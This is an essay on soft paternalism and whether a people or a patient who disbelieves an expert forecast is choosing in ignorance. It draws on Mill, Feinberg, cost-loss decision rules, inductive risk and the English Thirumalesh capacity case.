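# Rejecting an expert forecast: reasoned disagreement or ignorance?

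## What does soft paternalism allow when someone is about to make a mistake?

Paternalism is interference with a person's choices for that person's own good. Standard examples are laws that make motorcyclists wear helmets, compulsory pension contributions, and the closing of a public beach when no lifeguard is on duty. Private individuals can act paternalistically too, as when a doctor keeps a diagnosis from a patient to spare her distress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism* sets three conditions: the act interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, that person has not consented to it, and the only reason for it is a belief that it will make the person better off or serve her interests. Many real policies don't fit the last condition well. A ban on drunk driving, for example, protects the drunk driver but also everyone else on the road. Kalle Grill's *Paternalism* (2012)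 uses this ban to show how hard it can be to call a policy itself paternalistic.

Soft paternalism can also apply to whole populations. If experts warn a population that a course of action will probably end badly, it may still choose that course by referendum or through its legislature. Most liberal philosophers would say that whether anyone may interfere for the population's own good depends on whether the choice was informed, because most of them accept soft paternalism and reject hard paternalism.

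### Soft and hard paternalism

Soft paternalism permits interfering with someone's choice for their own good only when the choice is not informed or voluntary enough, while hard paternalism permits it even when the choice is both. For example, a soft paternalist may stop someone from drinking something harmful that she mistakes for lemonade. If she has read the label, understood it and decided to drink anyway, only a hard paternalist may stop her.

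The American philosopher Joel Feinberg introduced the distinction between soft and hard paternalism in 1971, at first calling them "weak" and "strong". Writers still use the terms differently. Some economists call paternalism soft when the interference is mild, regardless of what the chooser knows, and Feinberg came to think that only the hard kind was really paternalism.

In *Social Philosophy*, Feinberg tolerates soft paternalism because he thinks choices that a person does not make voluntarily are "just as alien to him as the choices of someone else". Protecting him from them therefore resembles protecting him from another person. According to C. L. Ten's *Weak Paternalism*, on The Victorian Web, soft paternalism allows intervention only when an act has bad consequences for the agent and the decision behind it is defective, while hard paternalism requires only the bad consequences.

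Richard Arneson, in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism*, thinks Feinberg's reason is overstated. A man who races his car down a foggy road on impulse may be acting entirely in character, and may endorse the choice even if it ends badly, so it is odd to call that choice foreign to him. Arneson is sympathetic to hard paternalism. He regards an absolute ban on interfering as fanaticism when the good at stake for a person is enormous and the interference very slight. Anyone who agrees with him will care less whether a person who refused a warning made an informed choice, which is nearly all that matters to the soft paternalist.

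### Mill's bridge

The standard illustration of soft paternalism comes from the last chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Later writers have based the distinction between "soft" and "hard" paternalism largely on his example, though Mill never used those words, as Antal Szerletics notes in *John Stuart Mill, soft paternalism and mental capacity*.

In Mill's example, a public officer sees a person about to cross a bridge that has been found unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill allows the officer to seize the person and turn him back. He argues that this does not really infringe the person's liberty, because liberty is doing what one desires and "he does not desire to fall into the river".

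The officer relies here on the condition of the bridge and on the walker's wish to stay out of the water. He has learned neither from the walker, and he presumes the wish because most people have it. Feinberg points out that this presumption may be false, since the man may want to fall, or to run the risk for the sake of something else. If the man still wants to go on after a full warning, Mill's principle makes the decision his alone, but the officer was still right to seize him at the time. Ten agrees, and adds that if the walker objects once he has been stopped, any further interference is wrong. The original seizure was not wrong, so long as the officer could not have known of the objection.

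In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody present can explain the danger to him. A soft paternalist would hold him back just long enough to find out whether he knows about the bridge. If he does know, and means to kill himself, the soft paternalist has to let him pass. Soft paternalism thus lets the officer delay the walker in order to inform him or find out that he already knows.

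Grill describes Mill's reasoning as an appeal to hypothetical consent, meaning what the walker would agree to if he had the facts. Many people are grateful to be saved from a dangerous slip. But hardly anyone foresees all the consequences of their actions, and Grill warns that if hypothetical consent applied wherever foresight fell short, it would allow far more interference than Mill would have accepted.

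### A certain harm and a mere danger

Mill narrows the permission in his next sentence. Where there is "not a certainty, but only a danger of mischief", he writes, only the person himself can judge whether his motive justifies the risk. Others ought therefore only to warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect properly.

Presumably, a walker who is certain to fall gains nothing by setting out, because he will never reach the far bank, but one who will probably get across may have an excellent reason to try, which the officer does not know. Mill treats the sale of poisons similarly. The state may require the seller to label the bottle, since the buyer "cannot wish not to know" that the contents are poisonous. It may not require a doctor's certificate for every purchase, because that would make poison expensive, and sometimes impossible to get, for people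 with legitimate uses.

Mill does not discuss an officer who sees someone approach a bridge that is dangerous but not certain to collapse, and who has no time to call out. On a strict reading of Mill's sentence, the officer must stand aside. Under Feinberg's version, he could stop the walker briefly to deliver the warning. Mill also does not say how likely a harm must be before it counts as certain. A bridge with a 99 per cent chance of collapse is strictly only dangerous, but it is hard to believe he meant the officer to treat it like a bridge with a loose plank.

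The distinction matters here because an expert forecast says how likely an outcome is, usually on the condition that someone takes a particular course. For example, hydrologists might tell a town that building on its flood plain carries a one-in-four risk of a disastrous flood within thirty years. Nearly every forecast about public policy has this form and therefore states a danger. If the town has heard the hydrologists out, it is in the same position as Mill's second walker, and *On Liberty*, read literally, allows others only to warn it. A soft paternalist who wants to go further has to argue that the warning did not leave the town informed.

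### Feinberg's scale of voluntariness

Mill divides people rather bluntly into those who can look after themselves and those who cannot. Feinberg replaces this division with a scale of voluntariness, and most choices fall somewhere between its extremes. A person assumes a risk fully voluntarily when she knows all the relevant facts and contingencies and is under no coercive pressure. Her choice is less voluntary if she is misinformed, acts from neurotic compulsion or on impulse, has been drinking, or has immature or defective powers of reasoning.

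Ignorance can make a choice completely involuntary, even when the person controls his own movements. Feinberg's example is a man who sprinkles arsenic powder on his scrambled eggs because he thinks it is table salt. He has chosen to eat salted eggs, not poisoned ones, so anyone who knocks the plate away is not objecting to his values or his taste. Feinberg also mentions a man who knowingly swallows a lethal dose of arsenic and who, unlike the first man, has chosen to die.

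According to Arneson, Feinberg holds in his later book *Harm to Self* that a choice must be "voluntary enough", and that the threshold depends on how large and how irreversible the threatened harm is. Grill suggests that we may require more voluntariness before accepting that someone gives up her life than before accepting that she gives blood. When her life is at stake, we may require so much that we could never be sure her choice was voluntary enough.

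The worse the outcome that experts predict, the better informed people must be before a soft paternalist will let their choice stand. But the severity of the harm is often part of the forecast. Someone who doubts the forecast will also doubt that they need to be so well informed, and the experts cannot settle that disagreement by citing the forecast again.

Szerletics objects that nobody can fix the threshold objectively. That seems right, but it may be less damaging than it sounds, since the law already uses many such thresholds, including the age of majority. A more serious worry is what evidence would place a particular person below the threshold. Feinberg allows us to presume that a self-destructive act is not voluntary merely because it is odd, but he insists that evidence can rebut this presumption and that any inquiry must ask whether the choice is really the person's own, not whether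 it is wise. Grill similarly argues that an observer who keeps calling an act involuntary merely because its results are bad, without looking at the agent's state of mind, is imposing his own standards of reasonableness. This is the source of the charge that soft paternalism turns into hard paternalism.

Feinberg discusses smoking as a danger that is well known and slow to arrive. Twenty or thirty years of heavy smoking bring a grave risk of lung cancer or heart disease. He is willing to call the risk unreasonable, but he denies that taking it is strong evidence of a nonvoluntary choice, because many rational people take it for the pleasure of smoking. He concludes that the state should constantly remind smokers of the medical facts, and might even tax smoking to make it less attractive. If the state banned smoking outright, it would be telling people that their informed judgments of what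 is worthwhile are less reasonable than its own.

### From one walker to a people

Soft paternalism can apply to a people only if the harm falls on the same people that makes the choice. If the town's new embankments send floodwater into the next valley, the neighbours can object that the town is harming others, and their objection doesn't depend on what is good for the town.

The town is also divided. *On Liberty* extends individual freedom to any number of people who agree on how to arrange matters that concern them jointly and concern nobody else. Mill finds no difficulty in this as long as they all continue to agree. A referendum rarely starts from such agreement. Suppose that 55 per cent of the town votes to build and 45 per cent votes against. The losers now bear a risk that they tried to refuse, and an official who blocks the scheme protects them from their neighbours, which is not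 paternalism towards them. Grill notices the same split in laws that restrict everybody. When some people welcome such a law and others do not, it is paternalistic only towards the others. The official's veto can therefore be paternalistic only towards the people who wanted the risk.

Someone must also act as the officer, perhaps a court, a second chamber, an agency with power to delay a decision, or a foreign government. Arneson writes that a nation's sovereignty includes the right to base its policies on "dreams and delusions rather than on facts and logic". Nobody thinks that the United States could send troops into Mexico to stop the Mexican government from enacting domestic policies based on demonstrably false claims, and then deny that it had violated Mexico's self-determination. Arneson raises this against Feinberg, who had explained a person's sovereignty over her own life by comparing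 it to a nation's. If nations may act on false beliefs without interference, the comparison suggests that people may too, which makes even soft paternalism look doubtful.

The argument probably does not protect every ignorant choice a people makes, although it would if applied to a people directly. Its example involves a foreign army, and surely much of the example's force comes from that. A domestic court that ordered a second vote after a public hearing of the evidence would be acting much more like Mill's officer, who holds the walker for a moment.

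### What a warning contains

An officer who shouts "Stop, it's unsafe!" is making a claim about the bridge and also telling the walker what to do. The second part is a recommendation, which requires both a forecast and a weighing of harms and benefits. Feinberg offers a way to separate the two. He says that someone deciding whether to take a risk should consider how probable the harm is, how serious it would be, how likely the risky course is to achieve her goal, how much that goal is worth to her, and whether there is a safer way to reach it. Experts can advise on the probabilities, and usually on the safer routes. Feinberg calls the worth of the goal "the intimately personal factor", and it makes it so difficult for an outsider to judge whether a risk is reasonable.

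He gives the case of a heart patient who could lengthen his life by living quietly but would rather keep working and risk a sudden fatal attack, in the hope of achieving something important. A cardiologist knows far more than the patient about the risk, but she has no comparable advantage in judging what the work is worth. If the patient accepts her figures and keeps working, he has rejected a recommendation without disputing the forecast.

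The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two people about to jump out of a window, one because he believes he will float gently to the ground and the other because he thinks it important to be spontaneous. A paternalist who corrects only mistakes of fact may restrain the first but must leave the second alone. Likewise, a soft paternalist has no factual mistake to correct if a town accepts the one-in-four risk of a flood and would still rather live by the river.

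Mill's example, then, covers a walker whom nobody has warned and one who believes the warning and crosses anyway. It leaves out a walker who hears the warning and is not persuaded. Perhaps that matters little when the bridge is visibly rotten and the walker need only look down, but someone given a forecast has much less to look at. Feinberg did imagine a patient who tells his doctor that she is mistaken about a drug, and counted him as ignorant. Suppose that Mill's walker understands every word the officer says and replies that the bridge will hold. Is he still ignorant of the danger, or has he now done all that an informed person has to do?

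## In what ways can a people say no to a forecast?

A people that goes ahead despite a warning may not have received it or may not have understood it. It may also have understood the warning but doubted the forecast, or believed the forecast and decided that the risk was worth taking. In Mill's example, an officer warns a walker that a bridge is unsafe. The walker doubts the forecast if he replies that the bridge will hold. If he nods without following what the officer said, he has not understood the warning.

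### Reasons for going ahead

Warnings often fail to reach people for mundane reasons. Hydrologists may put a town's flood risk in a technical annex that no newspaper reports, or officials may hold the report back until after the vote. Misunderstanding is harder to spot, because people can often repeat a warning they have not understood. A voter who hears of "a 40 per cent chance of a flood" may think that 40 per cent of the town will flood, or that the experts don't expect a flood because 40 is less than 50. The figure may also apply only if the town builds on its flood plain. If she misses that condition and thinks the risk is the same whatever the town does, she will see no reason to vote against building.

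Someone who doubts the forecast understands it but does not fully believe it. She may think the hydrologists are incompetent, perhaps because they missed the last flood, or dishonest, because a rival developer pays them. Or she may respect them but think their method doesn't fit this river, now that a new dam upstream controls its flow. Any of these doubts may be reasonable or unreasonable.

Some people accept the forecast but weigh the downsides differently from the experts. They may care more about what they would have to give up, be more willing to take risks, or value deciding for themselves.

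Feinberg's patient, who told his doctor that she was mistaken about a drug, was doubting a forecast. Feinberg gives him two other possible replies. The patient might say that he wants to harm himself. He then has the facts right, but his wish is so odd that he would have to convince an objective panel that his choice is voluntary. Or he might say that the pleasure will be worth the risk. Feinberg calls this perhaps the most troublesome reply, because it may express a considered hedonism, and he thinks that a state with the power to declare such convictions "sick" would inevitably misuse it. In this exchange the doctor says only that the drug is very likely to do harm, whereas in the other two she says that it will, so here the patient has some chance of avoiding the harm.

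Peoples rarely want a disaster for its own sake, so we can mostly set aside the wish to be harmed. The other two replies are much more important, because a soft paternalist will treat them differently if disbelief counts as ignorance.

### When is a warning worth heeding?

Meteorologists use a simple rule to decide when to act on a forecast. As Palmer and Richardson explain in *Decisions, decisions…!* (2014), written for the newsletter of a European weather-forecasting centre, someone faces a loss L if bad weather comes and can avoid it by paying a cost C for precautions. If p is the probability of the bad weather, doing nothing has an expected cost of p × L. Taking precautions costs C whatever happens. Precautions are therefore worthwhile when

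p × L > C, or equivalently p > C / L.

If precautions cost a tenth of the loss, a person should take them whenever the forecast probability is above 10 per cent. In one of Palmer and Richardson's examples, a regional governor must decide whether to evacuate a coastal city before a possible hurricane. The cost is that of the evacuation, and the loss includes human suffering.

Anyone who acts whenever the forecast probability passes a set threshold will often guard against things that never happen. Suppose a governor orders an evacuation whenever the chance of disaster is above 10 per cent. If each forecast gives a 20 per cent chance, about four in five evacuations will prove unnecessary, even if the forecasts are accurate. People who take a warning to mean "this will happen" may come to distrust forecasters who have made no mistake.

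Suppose the hydrologists now put the chance of a disastrous flood at 40 per cent if the town builds on the flood plain. A flood would cost the town 100 units, and building on higher ground instead would cost it 30, so the rule sets the threshold at 30/100, or 30 per cent. A voter who believes the forecast and accepts these costs should heed the warning, because the town would then lose 30 units for certain instead of an expected 40.

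Voters who never heard the warning can only go by the base rate, which is how often floods have struck towns like theirs. If that is 10 per cent, they are well below the threshold and will build. Voters who doubt the forecast may average it with the base rate, which gives 25 per cent, so they build too. Others believe the forecast completely but put their loss from leaving the river at 50 units instead of 30. This raises their threshold to 50 per cent, so they also build.

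| Voters | Chance of flood they act on | Cost of heeding | Threshold | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe the forecast and accept the costs | 40% | 30 | 30% | Don't build |
| Never heard the warning | 10% | 30 | 30% | Build |
| Take "less than half" to mean "no" | about 0% | 30 | 30% | Build |
| Doubt the forecast | 25% | 30 | 30% | Build |
| Believe it but value the riverside more | 40% | 50 | 50% | Build |

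If the hydrologists are right, the unwarned voters and the doubters are each making a mistake that loses them 10 units on average, because they accept an expected loss of 40 to save 30. The voters who prize the riverside are not making this mistake, because they accept the same expected loss to keep something they value at 50.

It is reasonable to use a base rate when no better figure is available. Palmer and Richardson judge forecasting systems against it, on a scale where decisions based only on past frequencies score 0 and decisions based on perfect forecasts score 1. A bad enough system scores below 0, and they advise its users to go back to the base rate. Someone who thinks the hydrologists are that bad should therefore act exactly as they would if they had never heard the forecast.

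### Risk, independence and things without a price

Under the cost-loss rule, a 40 per cent chance of losing 100 units is equivalent to a certain loss of 40, but many people don't treat the two as equivalent. People who buy insurance pay more than their expected loss to get rid of a risk, and gamblers pay to take one on.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey discusses two extreme attitudes in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956). The "minimax" rule is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. A town that followed it would stay off the flood plain, because it could lose 100 there and moving uphill costs only 30. The opposite rule, "minimin", is to choose the option with the best possible outcome. A town that followed it would build on the flood plain, because building there costs nothing if no flood comes. Neither town would use the hydrologists' 40 per cent, so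 a minimin town could believe every forecast and still refuse every warning.

Jeffrey thinks both rules are unreasonable as general policies, because people who follow them act as though nature responded to what people like and dislike. He allows that extreme caution is sometimes right, though he has no account of when. Most people are presumably somewhere between the two. A town that rather likes a gamble might wait until the risk reached 45 per cent, even while agreeing with the experts on every figure.

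A people may also dislike being told what to do. Suppose that some voters agree that higher ground would cost 30 units but would pay another 15 not to take instructions from outside experts. Heeding the warning then costs them 45 units, which raises their threshold to 45 per cent, so they build. Their objection makes more sense if heeding the warning means handing the town's planning powers to a national agency, or if they fear that giving way once will make the next demand harder to refuse. Otherwise it can look confused, since a town that votes to follow advice has made its own decision.

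The rule also requires the loss to have a size, which Palmer and Richardson acknowledge they have to assume even when the loss includes suffering. If a people will not set any price on an ancestral burial ground beside the river, the rule gives it no threshold, and a more accurate forecast from the hydrologists could not settle its choice.

### What would more information change?

Voters who never heard the warning may change their minds once someone tells them about it. If they believe it, their estimate rises from 10 to 40 per cent and they vote against building. A clearer explanation may do the same for those who misread it. But people in either group may also listen to the hydrologists and still doubt the forecast.

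Repeating the forecast to the doubters adds nothing, because they already have it. They need information about the forecasters and their method. A record of past forecasts can help them judge competence, a list of who paid for the study can help them judge honesty, and new measurements from below the dam can help them judge whether the method fits this river. In the example, the doubters don't need to be fully convinced. They give the forecast a weight of one half, and raising that to two-thirds would bring their estimate to the threshold of 30 per cent.

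Exaggerating the risk would be a bad idea even if nobody found out, though it might tempt the hydrologists as a quicker method. If they announced 70 per cent, people who gave the forecast half weight would arrive at 40 per cent, the figure the hydrologists believe. But voters who trust the experts and value the riverside at 50 units would see a risk above their threshold and give up something they had good reason to keep. If people did find out, the exaggeration would also confirm the suspicions of those who had thought the hydrologists dishonest.

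Information about the river will change the votes of people who prize the riverside only if it raises the chance of a flood above 50 per cent, but other information might also change their votes. Someone who has never lived through a flood may underestimate how much it would harm her. If she learned that the harm would be 130 units rather than 100, her threshold would fall to about 38 per cent, and she would vote against building. So even people who fully accept a forecast may be mistaken about other facts that bear on their decision.

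### The factual and personal parts of a risk

Feinberg's five considerations for judging a risk, which he took from Henry Terry's 1915 article on negligence, help to separate those facts from matters of value. Whether a risk is reasonable depends largely on the goal. Feinberg thinks it is unreasonable to drive at sixty miles an hour through a twenty-mile zone to be on time for a party, but it may be reasonable to drive at fifty to get a pregnant woman to the maternity ward.

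In the cost-loss rule, p is the probability of harm and L is its seriousness. The other three (the chance of reaching the goal, its worth, and whether there is a safer way to reach it) all go into C. Suppose the riverside voters hope a new waterfront will revive the town, which would be worth 80 units to them. They think it has a 75 per cent chance of succeeding, so it is worth 60 on average. A development on higher ground would be worth 10, so they would give up 50 by heeding the warning. If an economist showed them that waterfronts like this one succeed only half the time, the waterfront's average worth would fall to 40, and they would give up only 30. They would then vote with the hydrologists, even though their values had not changed.

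An expert could correct the voters about how often waterfronts succeed or how well the other site would do, but not about the 80, which records how much they want the town to revive. Experts can judge only part of a risk's seriousness, which Feinberg defines as the value or importance of what is at risk. Engineers can count the houses a flood would destroy, but they have no special knowledge of what it would mean to lose the old church.

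The distinction limits what the state may do. In Feinberg's view, it may stop a person from risking harm to himself only if the risk is both extreme and "manifestly unreasonable" in its "objectively assessable components". He adds that even when nobody disputes the probabilities, the decision may be impossible to assess objectively because it contains personal value judgments. He leaves open whether a manifestly unreasonable judgment of worth could ever justify interference.

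Many people think that in medical decisions the probabilities should come from the doctor and the values from the patient. Similarly, voters would take the chance of a flood from hydrologists and decide for themselves how much the riverside is worth. This division of labour is attractive, but to know whether voters kept to it, an observer has to find out what they believed and what they valued.

### Why the vote does not show the reason

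In the example, four different groups cast the same vote. If 55 per cent of the town votes to build, those voters might all have missed the warning, all have read it carefully and preferred the river, or be any mixture of the two. An official who knew only the result could not tell whether the town was ignorant.

A vote is a crude measure of belief. Jeffrey compares betting on whether the ice on a lake is thick enough to skate on with skating on it. A bettor who thinks the ice is four times as likely to hold as not can offer odds of four to one, so her odds show how confident she is. A skater can only skate or stay off, since "one cannot arrange to fall in only part way". A referendum is like skating, because someone who puts the chance of a flood at 29 per cent and someone who thinks a flood impossible both mark the same box.

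More votes would not necessarily show whether a voter doubts the forecast. The cost-loss rule compares C with p × L, so an observer can at most learn about that product from votes. A doubter who puts the chance of a flood at 25 per cent and the loss at 100 has an expected loss of 25. A voter who accepts the forecast of 40 per cent but thinks a flood would cost only 62.5 has the same expected loss. These two would vote alike in a hundred referendums, even if the cost of moving uphill were different in each one.

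Perhaps an observer could offer them bets instead, such as a ticket that pays £100 if the town floods. The doubter will pay up to £25 for it. Someone who believes the forecast will pay up to £40 if she values money equally whether or not there is a flood. But suppose money would be worth half as much to her after a flood, because the shops would be shut and there would be little to buy. The 40 per cent chance of a flood then counts for only 20 in the price she will pay, against 60 for the chance of staying dry. That ratio of one to three is the same as for someone who thinks the chance is 25 per cent, so she too will pay up to £25.

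Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. If an observer halves a person's probability for one state, relative to the others, and doubles the value of everything that could happen to her in that state, he will always predict the same choices. Leonard Savage's 1954 theory had seemed to show that a consistent person's choices reveal her probabilities. But Savage's conditions exclude only some forms of state-dependence, and Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane were among those who raised this objection in 1990.

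Despite this result, observers can sometimes learn what voters believe. They can sometimes separate beliefs from values when people can change the probabilities themselves, for example by paying for a dam. They can also ask people for their reasons, and such surveys are much better evidence than the vote count. Jeffrey compares betting odds to a column of mercury, which is a reliable sign of temperature only within a certain range, outside which other instruments are needed. A single referendum is well outside the range in which choices are a good sign of belief. Anyone who claims that a people rejected a warning out of ignorance therefore needs evidence from a source other than the vote.

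### Values inside the forecast

Even an observer who knew every voter's mind perfectly might be unable to classify every refusal as either doubt about the forecast or a different weighing of the consequences. This classification assumes that the forecast is purely factual, which many philosophers of science deny.

Their argument relies on inductive risk, Carl Hempel's name for the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, points out that evidence never completely proves a scientific hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We would demand much more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner concludes that scientists make ethical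 judgments as part of doing science.

Jeffrey answered that scientists should state probabilities, rather than accept or reject hypotheses, and let other people decide what to do. Suppose a laboratory tests a batch of polio vaccine that a physician wants to give to children and a vet wants to give to monkeys. The physician rightly needs to be surer that it is safe. If the laboratory only declares the batch safe or unsafe, it will serve one of them badly, but if it reports the probability that the batch is safe, each can apply their own threshold.

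Weather forecasting gives Jeffrey some support. Palmer and Richardson compared a single forecast, which says whether it will rain, with an "ensemble", which gives a probability based on many runs of a weather model. They tested how well each predicted, four and six days ahead, whether more than 5 millimetres of rain would fall in a day across Europe in the summer of 2014. For users whose precautions were very cheap or very expensive compared with the loss, the single forecast was no better than the base rate. The ensemble was useful to a much wider range of people. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stating a probability, because the two systems also differed in other ways.

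Rudner had foreseen the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports a probability of 40 per cent has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 40 per cent, and needed enough evidence to do so. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, though he admitted that Rudner's argument was one of the most serious difficulties for his view.

The stronger argument against Jeffrey is about what scientists do before they have a probability to report. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, examines a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical fed dioxin to rats. Pathologists have read the same slides of female rats' livers at least three times: for the original study, for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and at the paper industry's request in 1990. They counted different numbers of tumours each time. The seven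 experts in the 1990 reading could not agree on how to classify the growths, so they voted.

A pathologist who counts every doubtful growth as harmless will probably miss some cancers, and dioxin will look safer than it is. Counting them all as malignant will make dioxin look more dangerous than it is, and industry may have to pay for needless regulation. The usual remedy is to hide from the pathologists which rats received which dose. Douglas points out that this could not fully work here, because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers, and most of the doubtful growths were on those slides. She concludes that the pathologists had to consider which mistake would be worse. Politicians, who never see the individual slides, could not do this for them.

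Philosophers still disagree about how widely this argument applies. In *The Scientist qua Policy Advisor Makes Value Judgments* (2012), Katie Steele accepts that critics were right about Rudner's original argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise governments. Brian MacGillivray has rejected the argument for risk assessment. In *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (2019), Hicks, Magnus and Wright reply that his criticisms succeed only against some versions of the argument, because research involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. Jeffrey seems to be right that an expert should give a town a probability and not a verdict, but that probability will usually already depend on choices like the pathologists'.

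Suppose the hydrologists have an old parish record of a great flood and cannot tell whether it is reliable. The chance of a flood comes out at 40 per cent if they include the record and 28 per cent if they leave it out. They include it because they think missing a flood is worse than frightening people unnecessarily. A voter who knows all this may reply that 40 per cent is alarmist. She doubts the forecast because she minds needless alarm more than the hydrologists do, so she is also weighing the harms differently. She isn't missing any fact about the river. She could add that the hydrologists have counted caution twice, since the town's threshold of 30 per cent already allows for how bad a flood would be.

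Judgments of a forecaster's competence can also depend partly on which mistakes people fear. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) discusses a challenge in which machine-learning models predicted people's life outcomes rather poorly. If researchers wrongly conclude that such outcomes are hard to predict, social policy may be less effective than it could be. If they wrongly conclude that the outcomes are easy to predict, officials may expect too much of algorithms and misallocate public money. Two people could read the same scores and disagree about whether to rely on the models because one worries more about the first mistake and the other about the second.

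None of this lets people believe whatever suits them. Douglas insists that values never decide alone which hypothesis to accept, and she condemns seeing something in the data because one wants to see it. How much the mixture of values and evidence matters also depends on the numbers. The parish record is decisive for a voter whose threshold is 30 per cent, because it moves the forecast across that threshold. If the hydrologists had obtained 45 per cent with the record and 35 per cent without it, she could reject their cautious choice and would still need another reason to build, because both figures are above her threshold.

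## Is a person who disbelieves an expert making an uninformed choice?

Feinberg thinks that a person who disbelieves an expert is making an uninformed choice, at least when the expert is a doctor and the question is medical. In his example, a patient named Richard Roe asks Dr Doe for a drug and tells her she is wrong to think it harmful. According to Feinberg, the state treats medical questions as technical matters for experts, so it presumes that a layman who contradicts a physician on a medical fact is wrong. If Roe takes the drug anyway, he does not voluntarily take something harmful, because he doesn't believe it is harmful. In Feinberg's view, stopping Roe therefore protects him from his own ignorance and doesn't interfere with his free choices.

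If Roe says instead that the pleasure will be worth the risk, he accepts the facts and Dr Doe has nothing to correct. But Feinberg would not allow every such choice. If the drug gave an hour of mild euphoria followed by a violently painful death, Feinberg would presume that Roe was not choosing voluntarily, and would let him have the drug only if evidence showed otherwise.

Feinberg would let a panel hear evidence that a strange choice is voluntary, but he describes no hearing where Roe could show that Dr Doe is wrong about the facts. Doctors make mistakes, and if she had confused this drug with another, Roe would be the better informed of the two. So on Feinberg's argument, Roe is ignorant because his belief is false. The doctor's expertise is only evidence of that, though usually very good evidence.

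### When the expert gives a probability

Suppose Dr Doe says that a drug has a 60 per cent chance of damaging Roe's liver, and Roe puts the chance at 20 per cent. Roe takes the drug and his liver is fine. This does not show that he was right, since Doe also gave him a 40 per cent chance of avoiding damage. Liver damage would not have shown that he was wrong either, since he had allowed a 20 per cent chance of it. Unlike someone who mistakes arsenic for salt, Roe is doing what he intends, which is to take a risky drug. He and Doe disagree only about how risky it is.

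If 60 of the last 100 patients suffered liver damage and Roe denies it, he is wrong about a recorded fact, and Feinberg's argument still largely applies. But he may accept the figure and point out that most of those patients drank heavily, whereas he doesn't drink. He and Dr Doe then disagree about which patients he resembles. If she knows that the drug harms drinkers and abstainers equally, she should tell him. If he then has no answer, he begins to look ignorant.

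Disbelief also comes in degrees, and a patient who says the risk is 55 per cent when his doctor says 60 is hardly ignorant. We could count a disagreement only if it changes what the person does, as doubt changed some votes in the flood example, but then we couldn't tell whether a person's disbelief matters without knowing what the person wants. A hedonist who would take the drug at any risk below 70 per cent, for instance, would take it whether he believed the risk was 0 or 60 per cent.

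A weaker form of Feinberg's presumption still holds. Dr Doe's estimate is probably better than Roe's, and Roe would usually be wise to adopt it. But someone who trusts the worse of two estimates is not obviously uninformed in the way that someone who mistakes arsenic for salt is.

### Sudiksha Thirumalesh

In 2023 and 2024 the English courts had to decide whether a patient who disbelieved her doctors' prognosis could make her own decisions about treatment. Sudiksha Thirumalesh was born with a rare, degenerative mitochondrial disorder that has no known cure. Lady Justice King (2024) recounts in *Thirumalesh Chellamal Hemachandran v Sudiksha Thirumalesh (Deceased)* that it impaired her sight and hearing, weakened her muscles and led to kidney failure, but that she attended a mainstream school and was studying for A levels. In August 2022 she entered intensive care in Birmingham with pneumonia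 and Covid. From then until her death she depended on a ventilator, a feeding tube and dialysis every other day.

By October 2022 an independent specialist considered her terminally ill. By the end of March 2023 the hospital team was recommending palliative care, with a limit on dialysis. Dialysis was distressing and, because her blood pressure had fallen, might stop her heart. She went into respiratory arrest twice in July. The NHS trust that ran the hospital then made an emergency application to the Court of Protection, which hears cases about people who may be unable to decide for themselves.

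Sudiksha was fully conscious and could speak through a voice box. She wanted her doctors to keep her alive long enough to try an experimental nucleoside treatment in Canada or the United States. She knew her disease was progressive and might one day kill her, but she did not believe she might have only days or weeks left. She had outlived her doctors' expectations before, and she blamed her failing breathing on the after-effects of Covid. "I want to die trying to live", she told a psychiatrist. She put the treatment's chance of helping her at 50 per cent, and her whole family thought any chance was better than none, according to passages of the judgment that Mike Stone, a layman with an interest in the law, quotes in a 2024 commentary for Dignity in Care.

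Two psychiatrists reported on her capacity, meaning her legal ability to make this decision for herself. One thought from the start that she had it. The other, Dr Mynors-Wallis, wrote his first report without assessing her, because she refused to speak to him. He relied on research into long stays in intensive care and concluded that she lacked capacity, but changed his mind after meeting her that summer. By the hearing, only the trust still argued that she lacked capacity, on the ground that she was delusional.

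### The 2023 ruling

Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, courts must presume that an adult has capacity, and an unwise decision does not show that she lacks it. To rule that she lacks capacity, a judge must first find that she cannot make the decision, for example because she cannot understand, use or weigh the relevant information, and then that an impairment or disturbance of her mind or brain causes this inability.

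In August 2023 Mrs Justice Roberts found that Sudiksha lacked capacity. *When does disbelieving your doctor shade into incapacity?*, a commentary on the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy, sets out her reasoning at length. Roberts held that a person can use information to make a decision only if she believes it is reliable and true. Sudiksha did not believe her prognosis, so she could not weigh palliative care against further treatment. Roberts thought this quite different from an unwise decision, in which someone weighs the information and chooses badly.

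She added that the less certain a supposed fact is, the more careful a court must be before it finds that someone lacks capacity. This would give some protection to people who doubt forecasts, including medical prognoses, since forecasts are rarely certain. Roberts could be confident about the diagnosis, that the disease was destroying Sudiksha's ability to breathe, but less sure how long Sudiksha would live. Sudiksha died on 12 September, about five weeks after the hearing, so the doctors were roughly right.

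Roberts also gave a reason that did not depend on the prognosis. She found that Sudiksha had failed to take into account that nobody had made her a concrete, funded offer of the experimental treatment. Sudiksha was ignorant in the ordinary sense if she thought a place was waiting for her, but only optimistic if she knew there was no offer and hoped for one.

The requirement of belief came from Re MM, a case Mr Justice Munby decided in 2007 under the older law. He held that someone who does not believe information does not truly understand it and cannot use or weigh it. This view has some merit, since a driver who is certain that a warning sign is a hoax won't slow down for it, however well she understands the words. But a juror can understand a witness perfectly while thinking that he is lying, and she can still use his testimony, perhaps by asking what he has to hide. Belief also comes in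 degrees, so a patient who thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that her doctors are right has given their opinion some weight.

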